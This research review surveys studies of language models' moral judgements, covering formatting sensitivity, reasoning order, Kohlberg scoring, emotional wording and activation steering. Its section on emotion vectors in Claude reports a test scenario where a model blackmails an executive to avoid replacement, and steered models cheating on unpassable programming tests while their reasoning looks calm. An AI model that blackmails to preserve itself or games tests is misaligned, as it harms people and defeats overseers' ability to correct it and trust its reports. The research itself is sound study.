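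Lee and colleagues also chose dilemmas likely to expose inconsistency. They had a model answer 657 pairs in the role of five moral philosophers, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the pairs where the philosophers favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models answered "no" to both questions in about 30% of these pairs on average, but in about 17% of a random sample from the full set. No people answered the pairs, so the experiment shows that models are inconsistent about hard cases but not that they are more inconsistent than people.

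### Similar averages, different sensitivities

Language models do reproduce other parts of the human pattern. *A moral Turing test* reports that two early versions of GPT-3.5 judged personal and impersonal dilemmas differently, as people do, when given scenarios from Greene's collection. Because these scenarios are familiar, the models may simply have learned the published findings.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tests 52 models on the self-driving car dilemmas from the Moral Machine website. Proprietary models, and open ones with more than 10 billion parameters (numbers set during training), gave answers fairly close to people's. Like people's answers, their answers favored saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer. Updating a model did not reliably bring its answers closer to people's.

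These comparisons are sensitive to how the questions are formatted. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers, and they argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements do not hold. Giving models and people the same wording doesn't solve this, because a label that people ignore may still affect a model. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact questions that people had answered in earlier experiments, so it also checked separately whether the order and labelling of the options affected the models' answers.

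Sauter and Schirmer were more careful about format in their study of 22 models. They presented each dilemma in three formats, with the options in both orders, and repeated every version ten times. In the unaltered dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually chose to follow the moral rule at stake, and newer models from most developers did so more firmly than older ones.

Then Sauter and Schirmer added one of three details: an explicit statement of the good that breaking the rule would do, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship with the person affected. Almost every model became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that usually followed rules shifted about as much as undecided models, so how consistently a model follows a rule doesn't predict how much context will change its answers.

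On average, models shifted most when the benefits were explicit. People shifted most when the person affected was close to them (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3). This suggests that models respond relatively more to talk of consequences and people to relationships, but the evidence is weak. The models' averages came from hundreds of dilemmas, while the 132 people answered only 20, so the four-point gap between the effects of closeness and explicit benefits on people could easily be chance. Some models also don't fit the pattern, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which responded more to emotion and relationships than to benefits.

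### Reasons given before and after the verdict

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons influence its verdict by varying whether the reasons come first. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a range of models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must hit one of two individuals or groups. Sometimes the models wrote a chain of thought before deciding, and sometimes they decided first and explained afterwards.

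Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight counted as consequentialist, such as saving more lives or preserving more years of life, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. About 53% of the reasons in chains of thought were consequentialist, compared with about 62% in explanations given afterwards. The split in chains of thought is therefore nearly even on average, although Samway and colleagues describe them as mainly deontological. Deontological reasons were the majority only in dilemmas about gender and social status.

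Whether the models reasoned before or after deciding also affected their verdicts. When one group was larger, Samway and colleagues scored the models from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger). The average was 0.64 when the models decided first and 0.79 when they reasoned first. Choosing at random would score 0.5, so reasoning first roughly doubled the models' tendency to favor the larger group. An explanation written after the verdict can't change it, because a language model produces its text in order.

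The stated reasons may not have produced the better scores, since writing anything about the dilemma might help a model keep track of how many people are in each group. To test whether a particular reason matters, researchers could interrupt a model halfway through its reasoning, delete the sentence about equal treatment or change "five" to "one", and see whether the verdict changes. Samway and colleagues instead measured which reasons were common in models whose verdicts saved more people. These associations were stronger for chains of thought than for later explanations, which fits the idea that chains of thought influence the verdict. But they compare one model with another, so they can't show what led a model to its verdict in any given case.

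Reasoning before answering made the models' reasons less consequentialist but their choices more so. This apparent contradiction probably comes from how the reasons were labeled. Treating everyone equally counts as deontological, but models that often mentioned it also tended to save the larger group, presumably because five people outweigh one if each counts the same. Researchers face the same problem when they try to infer people's moral theories from their answers to trolley problems.

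Samway and colleagues also compared six reasoning models, trained to deliberate at length before answering, with similar models that lacked this training. The reasoning models chose to save the larger group more often. QwQ 32B scored 0.93 and its counterpart 0.77, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of a reasoning model scored 0.87 against 0.58. Rehren pooled experiments on people and found no reliable effect of reflection on consequentialist verdicts. However, those experiments mostly used dilemmas where saving more people means doing something horrible, whereas the models' dilemmas didn't involve pushing anyone in front of the car.

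Some kinds of reasoning make a model's verdicts less consistent. Lee and colleagues tried four instructions on their paired dilemmas. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or for a general moral principle before the answer, made models less likely to say "no" to both questions and more likely to favour a consistent outcome, although some models also began to say "yes" to both. Asking a model to give a tentative answer, argue against it and then answer again had the opposite effect, as did asking it to imagine the reversed version of the dilemma. Lee and colleagues suggest that later reasoning ends up defending an early inclination to do nothing. That would resemble Haidt's account of people, who reach a verdict quickly and then look for arguments. But it doesn't explain very well why imagining the reversed case should backfire, since that instruction asks for no early answer and draws attention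 to the inconsistency.

### Principled language

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that models have learned to sound like mature moral thinkers. They collected more than 600 answers from 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, to six classic dilemmas such as the trolley problem and whether to break a promise. Other models then graded the answers on the scale Kohlberg developed for people, which runs from avoiding punishment (Stage 1) through following social rules (Stage 4) to universal ethical principles (Stage 6).

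Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with roughly 20% of human answers in the baseline Kasat and colleagues used. About half of the human answers were at Stage 4, compared with a tenth of the models'. The models' answers were scored at nearly the same stage on all six dilemmas, and asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a philosopher made no significant difference.

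Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism. Their results show that models nearly always write in a principled style, but are weaker evidence that the principles have no influence. Two answers can both appeal to universal rights while discussing completely different facts, and the stage score reflects only the appeal to rights. A philosophy lecturer might also score 5 or 6 on every dilemma. Models learn from much writing by people who argue carefully about ethics, and then from raters who may reward such writing, so a typical adult speaking without preparation is an odd standard for their prose.

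More worryingly, some models gave high-stage reasons for what Kasat and colleagues classed as lower-stage choices. The gaps were largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen reasoning model. But Kohlberg graded reasons because the choice alone doesn't reveal the stage. In the Heinz dilemma, a man considers stealing a drug for his dying wife. He might steal it because he would be lonely without her, or because he believes a life matters more than property. Calling a choice "Stage 3" therefore assumes a link between choices and reasons that the scale wasn't designed to provide. In any case, reasons and choices were fairly closely related across all 13 models.

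People's explanations are an imperfect standard too, because a reason that someone gives afterwards may have shaped the verdict or may have occurred to them later. A model's later explanation is ambiguous in the same way. Chains of thought can influence an answer and still be incomplete. Kasat and colleagues cite experiments in which the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often omitted what had affected their answers. The best reason to expect progress with models is that a researcher can return a model to exactly the same point many times and change one sentence, which is impossible with a person.

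### What models can list and what they use

MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025) scores a model's reasoning, not just its verdict. It pairs 1,000 dilemmas with criteria written by professional philosophers, such as whether an answer considers everyone affected. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examines results in which leading models' answers typically satisfied between 60% and 75% of the criteria. Many readers considered these scores poor.

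Zhu and Lazar think the test was unfair because the philosophers listed relevant considerations while the models wrote essays, and a good essay leaves things out. When they asked models to write lists too, the lists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points on 100 dilemmas, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models' essays. In another comparison, on 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, the models' lists had more than twice as many points missing from the philosophers' lists as the other way round.

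Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86% of the philosophers' points in its list, although its essays scored only 54%. Its list covered more points than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model from 2025, so we can't learn much about skill from this test. Long lists also cover more points by chance, and we can't tell from them whether a model gives each point a sensible weight. Zhu and Lazar agree that listing considerations and organising them into a sound answer are different tasks.

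They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own rules. Rewriting those criteria more generally raised the models' essay scores by an average of 18.4 points. Some of the models' apparent weakness therefore came from the marking scheme, though a more general criterion is also easier to satisfy, however good or bad the reasoning is.

Models do not seem especially prone to overlooking outcomes. Points about consequences, harm and benefit were about as common among those that only the philosophers listed (917) as among those that only the models listed (878). So a model that says "no" to both questions about a deer could probably list the deer's suffering as a consideration both times. The deer experiment tests whether that consideration affects the model's answer.

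### Changing only the outcome

The tests of combination, updating and scaling are about feelings as well as beliefs. We don't have to assume that a model has anything like a feeling to test whether its verdict changes when the expected outcome changes, and whether a larger outcome changes it more.

Existing experiments do not quite answer the first question. Sauter and Schirmer added sentences that drew attention to a benefit already present in each case, and tried to keep the actual results of each act the same. These sentences made models more willing to break rules. The models may have been responding to the consequences, or to phrases that often come before an exception to a rule.

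Samway and colleagues varied the number of lives in each group from one to five. Models gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Part of it is inevitable, because a model can't cite the larger number when the groups are equal. The verdicts are better evidence, and most of the models compared in detail saved the larger group well over half the time. But a model that always picks the larger group gets a perfect score whether that group is larger by one person or by four. The score can therefore show that the number of lives affects a model's choices, but not how much each additional life affects them.

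A stricter experiment could use the footbridge case and vary two numbers in otherwise identical text: the workers on the track and the chance that the man's body will stop the trolley. With five workers and a 10% chance, pushing him saves half a life fewer on average than doing nothing. At a 50% chance, pushing saves 1.5 more lives on average than doing nothing. With fifty workers, it saves four more even at 10%. A model that weighs outcomes should be more likely to endorse pushing in the last two cases than in the first. A model that follows an absolute rule against killing would reject pushing every time, which is consistent and should not be counted as a malfunction. Endorsing the push at 10% but rejecting it at 50%, with the same number of workers, would be inconsistent with both approaches.

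In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues instead examined the trade-offs that models' choices imply. If a model is equally likely to choose saving ten people in one country and one person in another, its choices imply that a life in the second country is worth ten times as much as one in the first, even if its stated position is that all lives count equally. Gambles could extend this method to test how the value implied by a model's choices scales with the number of lives. Suppose a model is indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 50% chance of saving a hundred. Its choices then imply that a hundred lives are worth only twice as much as one. In the formula for feeling and numbers, this gives an exponent of 0.15, close to the 0.16 for British participants' spending on flood defences. If the implied value were proportional to the number of lives, the model would be indifferent at a 1%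 chance of saving the hundred.

Any such figure would need checking, because a model might refuse the gamble to avoid risk. If option labels can reverse its answers, some of the implied trade-offs will also result from the question's format. Repeating each choice with the labels and the order swapped would reduce the error from formatting, but not the effect of risk.

### From verdicts to conduct

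These studies record what a model says it would choose, and this includes the "action" that Kasat and colleagues compare with a model's reasons. Researchers also often insist on an answer. When a model refused or ignored the required format, Samway and colleagues asked again, up to ten times, whereas a chatbot's users would often have received the refusal or a summary of the arguments.

When models act as agents, running programs or sending messages for a user, the preference for inaction could either prevent harm or allow it. For example, an agent clearing old files from a hospital's computers might notice that some may belong to current patients. A model reluctant to act would say "no" if asked whether to delete those files. But the deletion is already under way, and the same model might also say "no" if asked whether to interrupt it, which would let the deletion continue. The agent's choice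 may depend on whether it treats finishing the task or leaving the files alone as the default, and none of the questionnaires measured that.

The nearest evidence comes from EgoNormia, a test Zhu and Lazar mention in which models watch first-person video and have to work out which social norms apply. The models did far worse than people, so they may lose some of the competence they show on written cases when nobody has described the relevant facts for them. The test measures understanding of norms, however, rather than action.

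Researchers could directly measure the gap between what a model says and what it does by describing the hospital to one copy and asking what an agent should do, then giving another copy the files and the tools in a simulation. The second copy might recognise the simulation, just as the people who pushed a virtual man off a virtual bridge knew that he was not real. Among people, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not reliably predict who would let the five mice be shocked, so a close match between a model's words and its conduct would be surprising and worth checking.

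All of the models named here came out before mid-2026, and developers have since released more capable ones. The newest of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were tested only in the list-writing comparison, which provides little evidence about the effects of inaction or wording. In Sauter and Schirmer's results, newer models with publicly available weights were more sensitive to context than older ones, while newer proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less so. The percentages for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 are therefore a poor guide to the latest models. The paired questions remain useful because they don't require agreement about the right answer. For example, anyone can ask a new model whether to have the deer killed and then whether to stop the friend from killing it.

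## Do emotions, or anything like them, shape language models' moral judgements?

Suppose the driver who hit the deer tells a chatbot, "Feeling remorse, I let my friend kill it," and asks whether that was acceptable. The word "remorse" might change the model's verdict. The model might also have an internal state that works like an emotional appraisal, such as people's horror at the thought of pushing a man. And it might feel something. Experiments can test whether emotional words or internal states change a verdict, but neither result would show whether a model feels anything, because a system could respond to emotional words and represent emotions without having any experience.

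### Adding an emotion to the story

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested how emotional wording affects the moral judgements of seven models. They took 4,678 short descriptions of morally contested behaviour from an online forum, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. GPT-5.1 rewrote each description twice, once with a positive emotion ("Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy...") and once with a negative one ("Feeling remorse..."). The rewrites did not explain why the narrator felt that way. The models then rated the original and both rewrites separately, from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy). Four people also rated all three versions of 100 descriptions.

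| Who rated | Average change with a positive emotion | Average change with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Positive emotions raised the average rating in six of the seven models, and negative emotions lowered it in five. The smaller models generally shifted more. Large changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Negative emotions lowered the average rating by about the same amount in both Llama models, but the changes varied twice as much across situations in the smaller one.

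Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims from the justice part of the ETHICS dataset, in groups of four. In one group, a woman expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, because it is her birthday, because his brother has died, or because she cheated on him. The first two claims are reasonable and the others are not. Adding the same emotion to all four claims sometimes led a model to rate the unreasonable pair above the reasonable pair. With negative emotions, this happened in 20% of groups for Llama-3.1-8B and 3% for GPT-5.1. Some of these reversals could be due to the change in wording rather than the emotion, so a neutral addition such as "On Tuesday" would be a useful comparison.

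This is good evidence that the wording causes the change in verdict, since the same model rated the same act with and without the emotion. But the emotion belongs to the narrator, and it may be a good reason to judge her differently. One template, "Out of [emotion]", states a motive, and cutting off a teenager's internet access out of compassion is different from doing it out of anger. Remorse, a negative emotion, raised the models' ratings, and relief, a positive one, could lower them. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse signals that the narrator recognises a wrong, while relief implies that she expected trouble. If so, the models were drawing conclusions about the narrator from her emotions.

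Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the models' systematic shifts, but four human raters are too few to establish this. One rated the negative versions 0.85 points higher than the originals, which accounts for most of the human increase. The other three raised their ratings by an average of only 0.04 points. The human shifts were about as large as those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, so people differ mainly from the smaller models.

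Giving a model a distressing news story and then an unrelated dilemma would be a closer parallel to a person judging in a bad mood. Any change in the verdict would be harder to justify, because the story contains no information about the act or the person who did it. But the result would not show whether the story changed the verdict through anything like an emotion inside the model.

### Locating a concept and changing it

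While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. These numbers are called activations, and there are 4,096 of them per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. To locate a concept such as fear, researchers give the model many texts that involve fear and many that don't, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other:

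fear vector = average activations with fear − average activations without fear

If a layer had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) with fear and (3, 2) without it, the fear vector would be (2, 0). Researchers could then measure how far the activations for a new text extend in that direction. This measure is correlational, so it can show that fear-related activity accompanies a verdict, but not that the activity affects the verdict.

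To test for an effect, they add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model is working, which is called steering:

new activations = old activations + α × fear vector

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. With α at 0.5, activations of (4, 7) become (5, 7). If the model's answer changes, the intervention caused the change. But the model may not normally use the concept in that way, especially if the researchers had to push the activations far outside their usual range. Weakening a concept that is already active is therefore often more informative than adding a large amount of it.

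### Moral concepts inside models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* to look for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to moral foundations theory, these are distinct parts of human morality. The researchers found vectors in seven pairs of models, using about 200 short scenarios for each concern and a similar number about breaches of ordinary social conventions. Each pair consisted of a model that had only learned to predict text and a version of it with further training.

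They checked the vectors against Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. They could detect all five concerns in all seven text-prediction models, so the models had learned to distinguish them before any preference training. Further training strengthened some distinctions and weakened others. Even at the layer where the separation was clearest, posts about a concern differed from the comparison posts by only 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations on average, so the two sets overlapped considerably.

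Yu and colleagues see this as evidence that morality has several distinct foundations, and against theories that reduce it to harm. That conclusion seems too strong, because they had sorted the scenarios by foundation before computing the vectors, and a model could probably also separate stories about theft from stories about hospitals. The vectors show that models can distinguish these concerns, but not that they judge each one by a different process.

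Steering provided causal evidence about the models' answers to a questionnaire, but not about their verdicts on dilemmas. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, adding the vector increased the model's score for that concern roughly in proportion to the amount added, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Steering also moved answers about political ideology and general values in the directions psychologists would predict, which suggests that the vector does more than make a model agree with statements on one topic. But a model that agrees more strongly with statements about care might still judge Footbridge the same way.

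The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations down into many narrower features, only a few of which are active at a time. In one Llama model, some of the features related to care were for physical suffering and others for emotional distress. It is hard to say whether a feature that responds to descriptions of suffering is more like compassion or a belief about an outcome. It could contribute to either, or the model might not distinguish them.

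### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for emotions directly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". They then averaged its activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed patterns common in neutral text.

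One of their checks resembles the updating test. A user cheerfully writes that she has taken some Tylenol, her pain is gone and she would like more. The vector for "terrified" was more active when the dose was 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening, than when it was 1,000 mg. The user was equally cheerful in both versions, so the difference must have come from what the dose meant. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that an emotion-like representation in a model can respond immediately to a change in the facts.

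The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating devised for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would then choose it about 77% of the time with the "blissful" shift and 15% with the "hostile" one.

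Strengthening the vectors also changed the model's behaviour. In one simulation, the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. (The researchers used this version because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test.) Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, while strengthening "calm" by the same amount lowered it to zero. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant.

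Weakening "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model then expressed few of the moral reservations it usually showed even when it went ahead. In one run it called the blackmail "ethically justified", which is the closest these experiments come to a moral judgement. The effect somewhat resembles removing an aversion that normally restrains a person. But the researchers measured how often the model committed blackmail, not how often it judged blackmail acceptable, and a model could become more willing to do something while still judging it wrong.

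A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal the influence of an emotion-like state. In programming tasks where no honest solution could pass the tests, strengthening the model's representation of "desperate" made it much more likely to cheat, yet in one example its reasoning looked calm and methodical throughout. Researchers who rely on the chain of thought could therefore miss such an influence on a moral verdict.

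### Steering a verdict on a dilemma

Sauter and Schirmer provide more direct evidence about verdicts. In their earlier comparison of 22 models, vivid descriptions of suffering had made models more willing to break a moral rule. They then looked for a vector for this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, using the model's activations just before it answered. For each dilemma, they subtracted the activations without the description from the activations with it, then took a weighted average of the differences. The weights were:

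weight = max(0, P(break the rule | suffering described) − P(break the rule | not described))

A dilemma in which the description raised the probability from 20% to 60% therefore had a weight of 0.4, and one in which it lowered the probability had a weight of zero. Sauter and Schirmer tested the vector on 32 dilemmas they had not used to find it. Subtracting enough of the vector removed the effect of the emotional description, and adding it made the effect larger. The model's scores on tests of knowledge, language and ethics fell by only about one to three percentage points.

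This shows that the vector causally influences a moral verdict, but it is less clear what the vector represents. Just before the model answers, its activations may already contain the answer, and the weights favour dilemmas where the answer changed. The vector could therefore partly represent "choose to break the rule" rather than "someone is suffering". Sauter and Schirmer also found vectors for explicit benefits and for close relationships, and steering with those worked too. All three details had pushed the model towards the same answer, so successful steering can't show that emotion and outcomes influence it separately.

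### Functional and felt emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has functional emotions. They mean that it expresses itself and behaves in ways that resemble a person influenced by an emotion, and that these patterns depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They stress that this does not imply any subjective experience. A felt emotion is one that is subjectively experienced, as when guilt feels unpleasant.

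Representing emotions helps a model predict text, whether or not it feels them. Much of its training text is about people, and a desperate character will act differently from a calm one. The same emotion vectors were active for users, fictional characters and the model's own replies. If activity in the "afraid" vector were enough for felt fear, a model would feel afraid whenever it read about a frightened character. Anthropic compares the model to an actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

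The representations also differ from human moods. A person's anger usually continues while they think about something else, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that tracked how Claude, or anyone else in the conversation, felt. The vectors mostly reflected whichever emotion was relevant to the current passage, although the model could retrieve an earlier one by referring back to the text. This difference does not prove that the model feels nothing, since nobody knows whether experience requires a persistent state.

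A model's own reports of its feelings don't help much either. When a user called Claude perfect, the version trained only to predict text replied that it was flattered, while the version with further training replied that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". The further training changed the reported feeling, which could happen whether or not the model felt anything.

### Would feelings and outcomes come apart?

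If a model had something like the human division, its activations would represent how repellent an act is separately from how good its results would be, and each would have its own effect on the verdict. Researchers could look for this by deriving an aversion vector from stories with no moral content, such as someone recoiling from a blocked drain, and an outcome vector from choices between saving a few crates of cargo and saving many. Neither source involves a moral verdict, which avoids the main problem with Sauter and Schirmer's vectors.

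They could then weaken each vector while the model judges four cases: pulling a lever or pushing a man, to save five workers or fifty. Suppose that the chance of approval is σ(O − A), where O is the weight of the lives saved (1 for five workers, 3 for fifty) and A is the aversion (0 for the lever, 3 for the push). If weakening a vector halves the corresponding quantity, the results would be:

| Case | No change | Aversion halved | Outcome halved |
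|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, five workers | 73% | 73% | 62% |
| Lever, fifty workers | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| Push, five workers | 12% | 38% | 8% |
| Push, fifty workers | 50% | 82% | 18% |

In this example, halving the aversion narrows the gap between lever and push without changing how much the extra workers matter, while halving the outcome makes the extra workers matter less and leaves the gap unchanged. Researchers would have to compare O − A rather than the percentages, because the same change in O − A moves the percentage less when it is near 0 or 100. If weakening either vector always reduced both effects, this would be evidence against the two being separate. Patients with vmPFC damage provide similar evidence about people, but in a model researchers can weaken one vector, restore it and then weaken the other.

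One objection is that language models may lack the human division between intuitive reactions to actions and reasoning about outcomes. Cushman traces this division to two ways of learning, but a language model has no experience of pushing anyone, and its training adjusts a single set of parameters. It may have learned from human writing that people recoil from pushing someone and also consider how many lives are saved, without having a separate mechanism for each.

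The objection is a good reason not to assume that the division exists, but researchers can still test for it, as they can in the brain, which is also a connected network. A negative result would be ambiguous because they might have chosen the wrong vectors, so they should first check that each vector affects ordinary choices, such as which crates to save. A positive result wouldn't by itself show that the model has two systems of moral judgement, because a model may have separable vectors for many pairs of concepts, including kinship and legality, without having two such systems for each pair.

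People's blood vessels tightened before they carried out attacks they knew were harmless. A further test could look for a similar reaction in the model by replacing the man on the bridge with a realistic mannequin and otherwise describing the push in the same words. If the aversion vector stayed active and continued to lower approval, even though the model correctly stated that nobody would be hurt, the model would have something like an action-based aversion. If the activity disappeared as soon as the text mentioned the mannequin, the aversion would depend on the model's beliefs about what the push would do.
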